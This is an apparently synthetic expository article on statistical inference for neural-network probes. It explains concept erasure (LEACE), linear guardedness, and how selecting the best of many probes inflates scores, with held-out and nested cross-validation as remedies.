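# Selecting the best of many probes: valid inference about whether a concept is present or erased

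## Probes, concept erasure and the two claims a search can support

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity predicts a concept, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement. Researchers commonly try many probes with different settings and report the best score. They use that score as evidence that the network represents the concept or, after trying to erase the concept, as evidence that little of it is left. Picking the best score affects these two conclusions differently.

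### Representations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them using the vectors of other tokens. The vectors that leave a layer are its representation of the text, also called activations or hidden states. In most current models, each layer adds its update to the vector it received, and the resulting running sum, which carries information from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the residual stream as the most common target for probing.

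To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through a frozen model, records the vector that represents each text at some layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from that vector. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues did this with true and false statements. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether each statement was true from activations in intermediate layers, and it separated the two groups well.

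A linear probe computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where x is the representation, w a vector of weights and b an offset, and predicts that the concept is present when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probe gives more probability to the wrong label. Most also regularise the probe by adding a penalty λ‖w‖², where λ controls how strongly the penalty keeps the weights small. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network with a hidden layer, can detect patterns that no weighted sum of the coordinates captures.

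A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its score on those data means little. Researchers therefore score it on examples held out from training. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, held out 20% of their examples when they probed Llama-3.1-8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They relied more heavily on test sets from other sources, because a probe may learn a feature that merely accompanies the concept in its training data.

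Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* that even a high held-out score shows only a correlation between the representation and the concept. It does not show whether the model uses that information for anything.

### Accuracy, AUROC and the chance level

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It needs a baseline, and the natural one is the chance level, which is the accuracy of the best predictor that ignores the representation. The chance level is 50% with two equally common labels and falls with more labels. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sets it at 5% for a probe that picks one of 20 list positions and at about 1.2% for one that picks one of 82 objects.

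When some labels are more common than others, the best predictor of this kind always guesses the majority class. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a set of biographies, 53.7% of them labeled male, so always guessing "male" is 53.7% accurate. In one of the paper's sets of tweets, 63.1% of the examples are in Standard American English and the rest are in African-American English. An accuracy of 60% is therefore above chance for gender in the biographies but below chance for dialect in the tweets.

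AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence on the mix of labels. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative examples score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score unrelated to the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however common the positive class is.

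AUROC also needs no threshold, which is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer it. Their probes produce scores on different scales, so no single cut-off would be comparable across them.

### Erasing gender from biographies

An eraser is a transformation of representations that aims to remove a concept and leave the rest alone. In the standard example, *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text. A recruiter might want such a classifier to recognise a nurse from her experience in patient support without taking her gender into account. The simple remedy is to delete first names and words such as "she" and "his", but the remaining words still carry hints of gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this remedy, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier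 recognised their true occupation shrank but remained substantial, and it still followed the occupations' existing gender imbalance.

Concept erasure therefore works on the vectors instead of the words. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) applied an eraser fitted to gender to the final-layer representation of each biography from BERT, an early language model. Logistic regression could then predict gender only at chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they refitted it on the erased vectors.

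How completely a concept can be erased without losing other information depends on the data. According to *TaCo* (2023), gender in these biographies can be guessed from occupation alone with at least 62% accuracy, because some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female. If a representation kept profession perfectly readable, a probe could recover the profession and guess gender from it. Erasing gender completely must therefore reduce accuracy on profession. The results of Simai and colleagues are consistent with this. Their nonlinear eraser lowers gender accuracy to about 56%, near the majority baseline, while profession accuracy stays at about 74%.

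### Linear guardedness

For linear probes there is an exact account of successful erasure. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if no linear predictor of Z from X achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss one uses to measure it (cross-entropy is one). Belrose and colleagues proved that this property holds exactly when all the concept groups have the same mean representation. For gender the condition is

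E[X | female] = E[X | male].

The proof in one direction is short. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over the group cannot be lower than the loss at that average output. If all groups share the same mean, the predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor.

For the converse, suppose the group means differ. With two groups, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights w, taken at the best constant predictor (where w = 0), is p(1 − p)(μ_male − μ_female), where p is the share of women and μ is the group mean. This gradient is not zero, so moving w a small step in the direction μ_female − μ_male lowers the loss, and the constant predictor is therefore not the best available.

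The theorem leads directly to an erasure method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes the component of each vector that covaries with the concept. Of all the affine maps that do this, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, it needs to remove only one direction.

Groups can remain distinguishable under this guarantee, even in a representation that consists of a single number. Let groups A and B be equally large. Every member of B sits at 0, three quarters of A sit at −1, and the remaining quarter of A sit at 3. Both means are 0, so linear guardedness holds, and a logistic regression fitted to its optimum gives the number zero weight. But a nonlinear probe that measures the distance from 0 separates the groups without error. Even the simple rule "A if the number is below −0.5" is right in 87.5% of cases. The theorem does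 not rule this out because accuracy is not a convex loss. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, which can differ from 0.5 for a linear score even when the means are equal. They also caution that LEACE estimates the means from a sample, so the equality holds on the data used for fitting but not necessarily on new data.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and confidence bounds

A held-out score is an estimate from a finite sample, and three statistical terms help describe how strongly it supports a conclusion. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, which here means that the probe's accuracy on unlimited new data equals chance. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed; *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* quotes a more general definition from the American Statistical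 Association. A 95% lower confidence bound is a number computed from the data by a procedure whose result is at or below the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. An upper bound is defined the same way, except that it is at or above the true value.

People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that the inverse probability fallacy is common even among people with advanced statistical training. Someone who commits this fallacy would take a probe's p-value of 0.01 to mean that there is a 1% probability that the probe is no better than chance.

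### What researchers search over

The definitions so far concern a single probe, but a study usually tries many, and together these form its probe suite. The probes most often differ in the layer they use. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends scanning the layers of every model separately, since a scan takes only one forward pass and a handful of probe fits, and found that the best layer beat the final layer by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC. The best layer is also hard to guess in advance. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looked for signs that a model had met malicious instructions hidden in its input, and the best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in one model to layer 92 of 93 in another. That paper chose each best layer on the same test set it used for the reported score, and it states that the score describes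 the strongest signal found and is not a separate evaluation of the selection procedure.

A text has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which token's vector to use or how to combine several. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests the last token, the mean, the maximum and a weighted average. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tries up to four such choices at every layer, each with both a linear probe and a small neural network. Testing several regularisation strengths further multiplies the number of fits. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tries five values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, for each probe.

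Training a probe from different random starting weights can produce different probes, so researchers must also choose among the random starts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their probes for detecting cyberattack requests from 100 random starts, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and scored it on separate test data. Selecting the start this way lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average. Architecture mattered far more, with a typical loss of 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design.

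Some searches proceed in stages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first fixed the architecture and found the five best layers, then compared architectures and token positions within those layers. Counting only the probes in the final comparison therefore undercounts those that could have been selected.

### A running example and two claims

Suppose a study probes a 32-layer model for one two-valued concept. At each layer, the researchers train 4 types of probe, from a linear one to a small neural network, each at 5 strengths of regularisation, with token position and random start fixed. They score all 32 × 4 × 5 = 640 probes on the same 1,000 held-out examples, 500 with each label, so the chance level is 50%. None of these sizes is unusual. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Bajwa and Poesio score their sycophancy probes on a mathematics test set of 1,000 examples, 500 from each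 class.

Write a₁, …, a₆₄₀ for the true accuracies of the probes, meaning the accuracies they would have on unlimited new data from the same source. The study can aim at either of two claims:

- **The presence claim** is that some probe beats chance, or max aⱼ > 0.5. One probe with a true accuracy above 50% is enough to establish it.
- **The absence claim** is that no probe in a stated class beats chance by more than a stated margin ε, or aⱼ ≤ 0.5 + ε for every probe in the class. One counterexample is enough to refute it.

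Researchers usually make the absence claim about erased representations, where leakage is the amount by which a probe's true performance exceeds chance. They have also made it about ordinary representations. Belinkov cites studies that took low probing accuracy as a sign that the representation does not encode the property at all.

Trying 640 probes makes it easier to conclude wrongly that a concept is present, because each extra probe is another chance at a lucky score on the 1,000 test examples. The highest score therefore tends to overstate how well the winning probe can predict the concept. A claim that the concept is absent is at greater risk from too narrow a search, since a stronger probe outside the suite may succeed where all 640 fail. Lucky scores also affect this claim, but they count against it by making a complete erasure look incomplete.

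## How choosing the best probe inflates its score

Part of the winning probe's score usually comes from luck on the particular test examples, and that part does not carry over to new data.

### True accuracy plus noise

The observed accuracy of probe j is âⱼ = aⱼ + eⱼ, where aⱼ is its true accuracy and eⱼ is the error from scoring it on a finite test set. If the researchers choose one probe before seeing any scores, eⱼ averages zero over repeated test sets, so the score is unbiased. If they instead choose the probe with the highest score, that score is biased upward. Suppose two probes each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is equally likely to score 48% or 52%, independently of the other. The higher score is 52% in three cases out of four, so it averages 51%.

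The same thing happens in any suite. Let w be the probe with the highest observed score and b the probe with the highest true accuracy. Since w won, â_w is at least as high as â_b. Averaging over test sets gives

E[â_w] ≥ E[â_b] = a_b ≥ E[a_w].

On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the best true accuracy in the suite, which is at least as high as the winner's true accuracy. The selection optimism, E[â_w] − E[a_w], is the sum of these two gaps.

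### The expected maximum

The effect is easiest to calculate when the representation contains no information about the concept, so that every aⱼ is 50%. Let M be the largest of k errors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ Σⱼ E[exp(t·eⱼ)] = k·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of k positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the last is a standard formula for the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it becomes

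E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln k).

This derivation does not assume that the errors are independent. It also covers accuracy scores, which are only approximately normal, because Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound on E[exp(t·eⱼ)].

In the running example, a probe that guesses each label half the time has σ = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. A single probe passes a one-sided 5% test at 50 + 1.645 × 1.58 = 52.6%. For 640 probes, √(2 ln 640) is 3.59, so the expected best score is at most 50 + 3.59 × 1.58 = 55.7%. If the probes are independent, the expected best score is 3.11σ above 50%, or 54.9%, by numerical integration.

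*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) quotes a closed-form approximation for independent normal scores that gives 54.7% here. This is slightly low because the approximation omits a term of 0.577σ/√(2 ln k). Adding that term gives 55.0%.

A score of 54.9% would have a p-value of about 0.001 if it came from a single planned test. But it is an ordinary best score among 640 independent probes that have learned nothing, and about 32 of those probes would pass the 52.6% threshold. Researchers can correct for this with adjusted thresholds or permutation tests, which a later section explains.

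The next table gives the expected best score for other numbers of independent, uninformative probes and other test-set sizes. The row for 32 probes corresponds to one probe per layer.

| | 250 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 4,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for a single probe | 55.2% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Expected score, 1 probe | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expected best of 32 | 56.5% | 53.3% | 51.6% |
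| Expected best of 640 | 59.8% | 54.9% | 52.5% |
| Expected best of 6,400 | 61.8% | 55.9% | 53.0% |

With 1,000 test examples, going from 640 probes to 6,400 raises the expected excess over 50% by only one point, because the excess grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of probes. Quadrupling the test set halves the excess for any number of probes. To go from 32 probes to 640 without increasing the expected excess, a study would need about 2.3 times as many test examples. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026), a paper on software for small scientific datasets, likewise describes the bias as growing with the search space and shrinking slowly with sample size.

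### Correlated probes

The 640 probes in the running example are probably not independent. They come in groups of five that share a layer and probe type and differ only in regularisation strength. Neighbouring layers also hold similar vectors, because each layer adds its update to the same residual stream.

The inflation depends on how often the probes make the same predictions. If two uninformative probes agree on a share s of the test examples, their errors have a correlation of 2s − 1. Their errors are therefore uncorrelated if they agree on half the examples, even though they share a test set, and have a correlation of 0.8 if they agree on 90%.

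Suppose the errors of every pair of probes have the same correlation ρ. Each error splits into a part common to all the probes, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to one probe, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part shifts all the scores equally and averages zero, so only the specific part inflates the expected best score. The expected maximum error is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. At ρ = 0.8, the expected best score among the 640 probes falls from 54.9% to 52.2%.

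That average is below the 52.6% threshold, but the common part varies by about 1.4 points from one test set to another. The best probe passes the threshold in about 39% of searches, compared with 5% for a single probe. When the common part is high, many probes score well at once, so a run of good scores across neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than the number of layers suggests.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A standard bound guarantees that a test set of 50,000 images can score about 257,000 models with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting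 for the similarity between models raised that number about fourfold.

These guarantees assume that researchers fix the list of candidates before scoring any of them. If they use earlier scores to build later candidates, the bias can grow much faster. Mania and colleagues point out that one simple strategy of this kind, similar to combining selected models, can produce a bias of order √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n), where n is the number of test examples.

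### The effective number of probes

Researchers often summarise correlation by an effective number of tests, meaning the number of independent tests that would behave like the correlated ones. Geneticists use this idea because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* is

k_eff = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k),

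where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With no correlation, all the eigenvalues equal 1 and k_eff = k. With perfect correlation, one eigenvalue equals k, the rest are 0, and k_eff = 1.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on what the independent tests are supposed to reproduce. Take the 640 probes with pairwise correlation 0.8:

- Their expected best score of 52.2% matches that of seven or eight independent probes.
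- In 5% of searches their best score exceeds about 54.6%, as it would for about 26 independent probes.
- The eigenvalue formula above gives 231.
- Another eigenvalue formula, by Li and Ji, gives 129.

The first two figures differ because correlated normal scores behave more like independent ones at stricter thresholds. An effective number that suits one threshold can therefore be wrong for another, and neither number can be used to calculate the inflation of the expected best score unless it was calibrated for that purpose. The formulas can still work well on the data on which researchers have checked them. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* compared several with simulations and found good agreement for two, including Li and Ji's.

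Mania and colleagues give a bound that groups similar classifiers rather than using a single effective number. The bound depends mainly on the number of groups, but a second term still depends on the total number of candidates. That term shrinks as the classifiers within a group become more alike, so near-duplicates add only a little to the bound. Gröger and colleagues make a similar point about searches over pairs of layers. Correlation between neighbouring layers lowers the effective number of comparisons, but a larger search still inflates the maximum more.

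### When the optimism is large and when it is negligible

So far every probe has had the same true accuracy. Suppose instead that one of 640 independent probes has a true accuracy of 60% and the other 639 are at chance. The others rarely reach 60% by luck, so the informative probe is almost always selected, and the selection optimism is only about 0.02 points.

If the true accuracy of the only informative probe is lowered to 53%, it wins only about one search in eight, because the best of the other probes scores 54.9% on average. The winning score averages about 55%, but the winner's true accuracy averages only 50.4%.

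Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that covers all these cases. They replaced ln k in the formula for the expected maximum with the mutual information between the identity of the winner and the observed scores:

|E[â_w − a_w]| ≤ σ√(2·I(w; â)).

When the scores alone determine the winner, this information equals the entropy of the winner's identity, which measures how unpredictable the winner is from one test set to another. If all k probes are equally likely to win, the entropy is ln k, which gives the earlier bound. If the same probe always wins, the entropy and the bias are both zero. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which had a higher true value than the rest. As its lead grew from 1 to 4 standard deviations, both the entropy and the bias fell.

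The optimism is therefore largest when the test set is small, the candidates are many and dissimilar, and their true scores are nearly equal. It also affects probes that perform above chance. If 640 independent probes all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest-scoring one would score almost 84% on average. In practice the effect can be small. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the best of twelve layers inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the task.

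Inflation from choosing the best probe is a particular problem when erasure has worked. All the probes then have true accuracies close to 50%, so which one scores highest depends mostly on noise. The noise is also greatest there, because the standard deviation of an accuracy score, √(a(1 − a)/n) for true accuracy a and n test examples, peaks at a = 50%. With 1,000 test examples, it is 1.6 points at 50% accuracy and 0.7 at 95%. Two points of inflation barely change the interpretation of a probe that scores 95%, but after erasure, when the quantity of interest is a small excess over chance, they could account for all the apparent leakage.

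Some linear probes don't have this problem. If researchers fit LEACE and a logistic regression on the same examples, LEACE makes the two groups' means exactly equal on those examples, so the regression learns zero weights. It then gives every example the same label and scores exactly 50% on a balanced test set. Choosing the best of several such probes can't inflate the score, because they all score the same. Nonlinear probes' predictions still vary from one example to the next, so their scores contain plenty of noise and selection can inflate them.

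### Varma and Simon's data without signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how much selection makes error estimates too optimistic when the classes do not differ. They were concerned with microarray studies, which measure thousands of genes in a few patients. Each simulated dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, and 6,000 features drawn from the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

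They scored classifiers by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, trains on all but one part, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. They tried many settings for each type of classifier and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. They tuned one parameter for nearest shrunken centroids and searched a grid over two parameters for a support vector machine. They then trained each classifier with its chosen setting on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

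The error on new samples was 50%, as expected. The cross-validated error of the selected setting was on average 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, which is 12.2 and 8.3 percentage points too low. The estimate was more than 20 points too low in 22.2% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and in 25.3% for the support vector machine.

These figures are plausible given the size of the datasets. If the 40 predictions were independent, σ would be 7.9 points, and choosing the best of about ten independent scores would produce an average optimism of 12.2 points. The comparison is rough because cross-validation reuses the same samples for training, so its errors are not independent.

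Varma and Simon explain the bias by supposing that K settings all have the same true error, and that each independent estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. The probability that the lowest estimate falls below the true error is then 1 − (1/2)^K, which is about 97% for five settings.

The bias largely disappeared when Varma and Simon repeated the tuning inside every fold (nested cross-validation), so that the samples used for scoring were not used to choose the setting. On the data without signal, the estimated error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%. On simulated data in which 10 of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Both estimates are slightly too high, which they attribute to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

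They used datasets of only one size. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* later ran noise simulations at several sizes and found no departure from chance at any size with either nested cross-validation or a separate test set. Scores were overoptimistic only when the validation method pooled training and test data. The upward bias comes from reusing the data, though a small sample does make each score noisier.

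### Cawley and Talbot on overfitting the selection criterion

Varma and Simon's classifiers had the same true error at every setting, so selection could not pick a worse one. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied data with real signal, where a noisy selection can also pick a worse classifier. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution and tuned kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear classifier, to minimise its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error kept falling throughout tuning, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning fitted peculiarities of the sample.

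Cawley and Talbot trained classifiers on a fixed set of 256 examples and chose their settings separately with each of 100 validation sets. When the validation sets had 256 examples instead of 64, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones, and fewer of them led to a high true error.

They found that more flexibility could also hurt on 13 standard benchmarks, where they compared a version of the classifier that applies one scale to all input features with a version that tunes a separate scale for each. The simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible one on only one. The flexible version can reproduce the simpler one by setting all its scales equal, so it would never do worse if tuning were perfect. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version did better on the criterion used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%,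 against 16.7% for the simpler one. A larger probe suite carries the same risk, because it may contain a better probe but also give a noisy search more ways to choose a worse one.

Finally, Cawley and Talbot measured how much the estimated error changes when researchers tune once on all the data before cross-validating, instead of repeating the tuning in every fold. Tuning once lowered the estimate on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even though they tuned only two settings. Many of these differences were as large as typical differences between competing classifiers.

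The bias can also favour one method over another. Another common shortcut is to tune the settings on the first five splits of the data and use their median values for every split. On the heart-disease data, this shortcut lowered the reported error by 1.01 points for kernel ridge regression but by only 0.27 for a Gaussian process classifier. If probe types differ in this way, comparing their best scores can rank them incorrectly.

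## Choosing the probe on one part of the data and scoring it on another

The winning probe's score is biased because researchers use the same examples to choose the probe and score it. Held-out reselection removes this bias by letting researchers search as widely as they like on one part of the data, then score only the winner on another part.

### Training, validation and test sets

The simplest version divides the data into three sets:

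1. Fit every probe in the suite on the training set.
2. Score every probe on the validation set and keep the best one.
3. Score that probe once on the test set and report the result.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this scheme for probes of a model's confidence. It picks the layer with the lowest calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) on the validation set, then evaluates that layer's probe once on the test set. It repeats this procedure for every model, dataset and random seed.

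Preprocessing has to follow the same split. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* standardises the features in all three sets with means and standard deviations from the training set alone. It also breaks ties in favour of stronger regularisation and earlier layers.

Researchers can also choose a probe by cross-validation within the training data. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of their model this way and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They did not use their evaluation sets to choose the layer, so the choice could not bias the scores on those sets.

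In the running example, suppose the researchers choose among the 640 probes on 500 of the 1,000 examples and score the winner on the other 500. If the probes are independent and the representation contains no information about the concept, the winner's accuracy averages 57.0% on the first half and 50% on the second. The researchers test only one probe on the second half, so they can use the ordinary accuracy threshold for significance at the 5% level, which is 53.7% for 500 examples.

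Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step. If one probe has a true accuracy of 60% and the rest are at chance, choosing on 500 examples picks that probe about 90% of the time, compared with more than 99% on 1,000.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every example for both steps, but never for both at once:

1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
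2. Run the whole search on the remaining data, using an inner cross-validation to score every probe.
3. Refit the winner on all the remaining data and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for every outer fold, searching afresh each time, and average the scores.

Nested cross-validation takes K_o(K_i·k + 1) fits for K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and k candidates, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). With five outer and five inner folds, the 640 candidates in the running example need 16,005 fits. Baygin and colleagues add that the extra fits may bring little benefit when researchers specify the model completely in advance and have a large untouched test set.

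*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used this method to test whether a model's activations predict that its code will be correct before it has written any. The data were one vector from the end of the prompt for each of 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco searched all 40 combinations of 8 layers and 5 regularisation strengths.

Di Cicco made 50 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data, rather than using a fixed set of outer folds. Within each training set, five-fold cross-validation was used to choose the layer and regularisation strength together. After refitting, the selected probes had an average test AUROC of 0.881. Di Cicco applied the same nested tuning to a baseline that used only prompt length, so neither score benefited from tuning on test data. The baseline reached 0.657.

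Some studies use a version that needs less computation but does not separate the data completely. *Character Information in Language Models* divides its data into three folds and fits one set of probes per fold, each trained on the other two. To choose a layer for fold 1, it takes the layer with the best scores on folds 2 and 3. But the probes that produced those scores had fold 1 in their training data, so fold 1 still influences the choice. The paper acknowledges that its selection is not fully nested.

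*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem when choosing among eight regularisation strengths. It scores each of five folds with a probe whose strength was chosen using only the other four, by training on three and testing on the remaining one.

### When the folds choose different layers

A nested score estimates how well the whole search procedure performs, including its choice of layer, not how well any single layer performs. In Di Cicco's 50 splits, layer 30 won 16 times, layer 29 won 13 times, layer 33 won 8 times, and the other five layers shared the remaining 13 wins. The AUROC of 0.881 is an average over probes from all eight layers, so reporting it as layer 30's score would be wrong. Di Cicco calls it a "procedure-level" estimate and publishes each layer's number of wins next to it.

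In Di Cicco's separate sweep, the eight layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. The selected layer changed from split to split because the layers were almost equally good. If the selected layer changed and the outer scores also varied widely, the search itself would be unreliable.

Researchers who need one final probe can rerun the inner search on all the data and report the nested score as an estimate of its performance. To make a claim about a particular layer, they must name it in advance or test it on new data. They can also avoid choosing a single layer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) averaged the predictions of the five layers with the best cross-validated scores. This gave an AUROC of 0.954 for detecting false statements, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer.

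Agreement between folds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the folds share data. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained probes to identify which one. In one comparison, they chose the probe's layer on two random seeds and scored the probe on the third. They chose layer 60 in all three rotations, but any two rotations shared one of the seeds used to choose the layer.

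Error bars are also too narrow when they are calculated from repeated splits of the same data. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, calculated over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeated splits measure how much the result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with a new dataset. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC, applied to the 178 correct and 266 incorrect programs, gives about ±0.035.

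### Bracketing the strongest probe

The held-out score and the best observed score lie, on average, on either side of the true accuracy of the strongest probe in the suite. This follows from the inequality derived earlier, in which a_b, the highest true accuracy in the suite, lies between the winner's average true accuracy, E[a_w], and the expected best observed score. The test examples played no part in choosing the winner w, so its test score also averages E[a_w]. This gives

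E[test score of w] = E[a_w] ≤ a_b ≤ E[maxⱼ âⱼ],

where âⱼ is the validation score of probe j.

The table shows the bracket for 640 independent probes when researchers choose on 1,000 examples and score the winner on new ones.

| True accuracies | Expected held-out score | Strongest probe | Expected best observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 54.9% |
| One at 53%, the rest at 50% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
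| One at 60%, the rest at 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| All at 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.9% |

For a presence claim, the held-out score is conservative. If the selected probe truly beats chance, at least one probe does, even if the search missed a better one. But the score can badly understate the accuracy of the strongest probe. In the second row, the search usually picks an uninformative probe that scores about 50%, although another probe in the suite has a true accuracy of 53%. This is a serious weakness for erasure claims, which depend on the strongest probe.

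The bracket holds only on average. Near chance, a held-out score from a single test set of 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it can easily exceed a_b. With cross-validation, all three quantities also refer to probes trained on only part of the data, which may be somewhat weaker than probes trained on all of it.

An upper bound is useful when researchers want to show that performance is poor. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether probes that detect underspecified questions still work in a domain left out of training. For each held-out domain, it reported the score of the best of at least 33 layers, chosen using scores on that same domain, and labeled these results optimistic upper bounds. Choosing the layer this way makes transfer look stronger, so it cannot explain the paper's conclusion that transfer is weak in some domains.

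### How much optimism recent studies measured

Three recent papers compared ordinary scores with scores from held-out selection or nested cross-validation, and all three found small differences.

| Study | Candidates | Examples | Ordinary score minus held-out or nested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Character Information in Language Models* | 12 layers | 800 per task | 0.001 to 0.019 (accuracy) |
| Lee and colleagues | All layers of each model | 4,135 to 20,000 | At most 0.010 in either direction (AUROC) |
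| Cho and colleagues | 10 subspace sizes | 817 questions | +0.005 and −0.026 (AUROC) |

The first range, which covers averages over 16 models for each task, is about what we would expect from noise. If 12 independent layers all had a true accuracy of 80%, choosing the best one on 800 examples would inflate its score by 2.3 points. Correlation between layers lowers that figure. Because the selection was not fully nested, the true optimism may be somewhat larger than the paper reports.

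Lee and colleagues had much more data and a strong signal, with AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.963 for the best layers. With 4,135 examples, classes of equal size and an AUROC of 0.94, the standard error is about 0.004, so choosing the best of 32 independent and equally good layers would add only about 0.008 to the AUROC.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) projects activations onto a few dimensions, then probes them for whether an answer is correct. It compares an ordinary score with one from a nested procedure, but the difference does not measure how much choosing the best of many probes inflates its score, because the ordinary score always used eight dimensions while the nested procedure chose among ten settings. For GPT-2-Large the nested procedure scored higher, 0.788 against 0.761, which made the "bias" negative. The comparison covers only two models, and both differences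 are smaller than the standard deviation of the scores across folds, which was 0.04 to 0.05.

Selection still matters despite these results, which come from searches of far fewer than 640 probes and mostly from signals far above chance. An inflation of 0.01 is trivial for an AUROC of 0.95. When there is no signal to find, selection inflates the score by 4.9 points in the running example, and by more in Varma and Simon's simulations. None of the three papers made its comparison on representations from which the concept had been erased.

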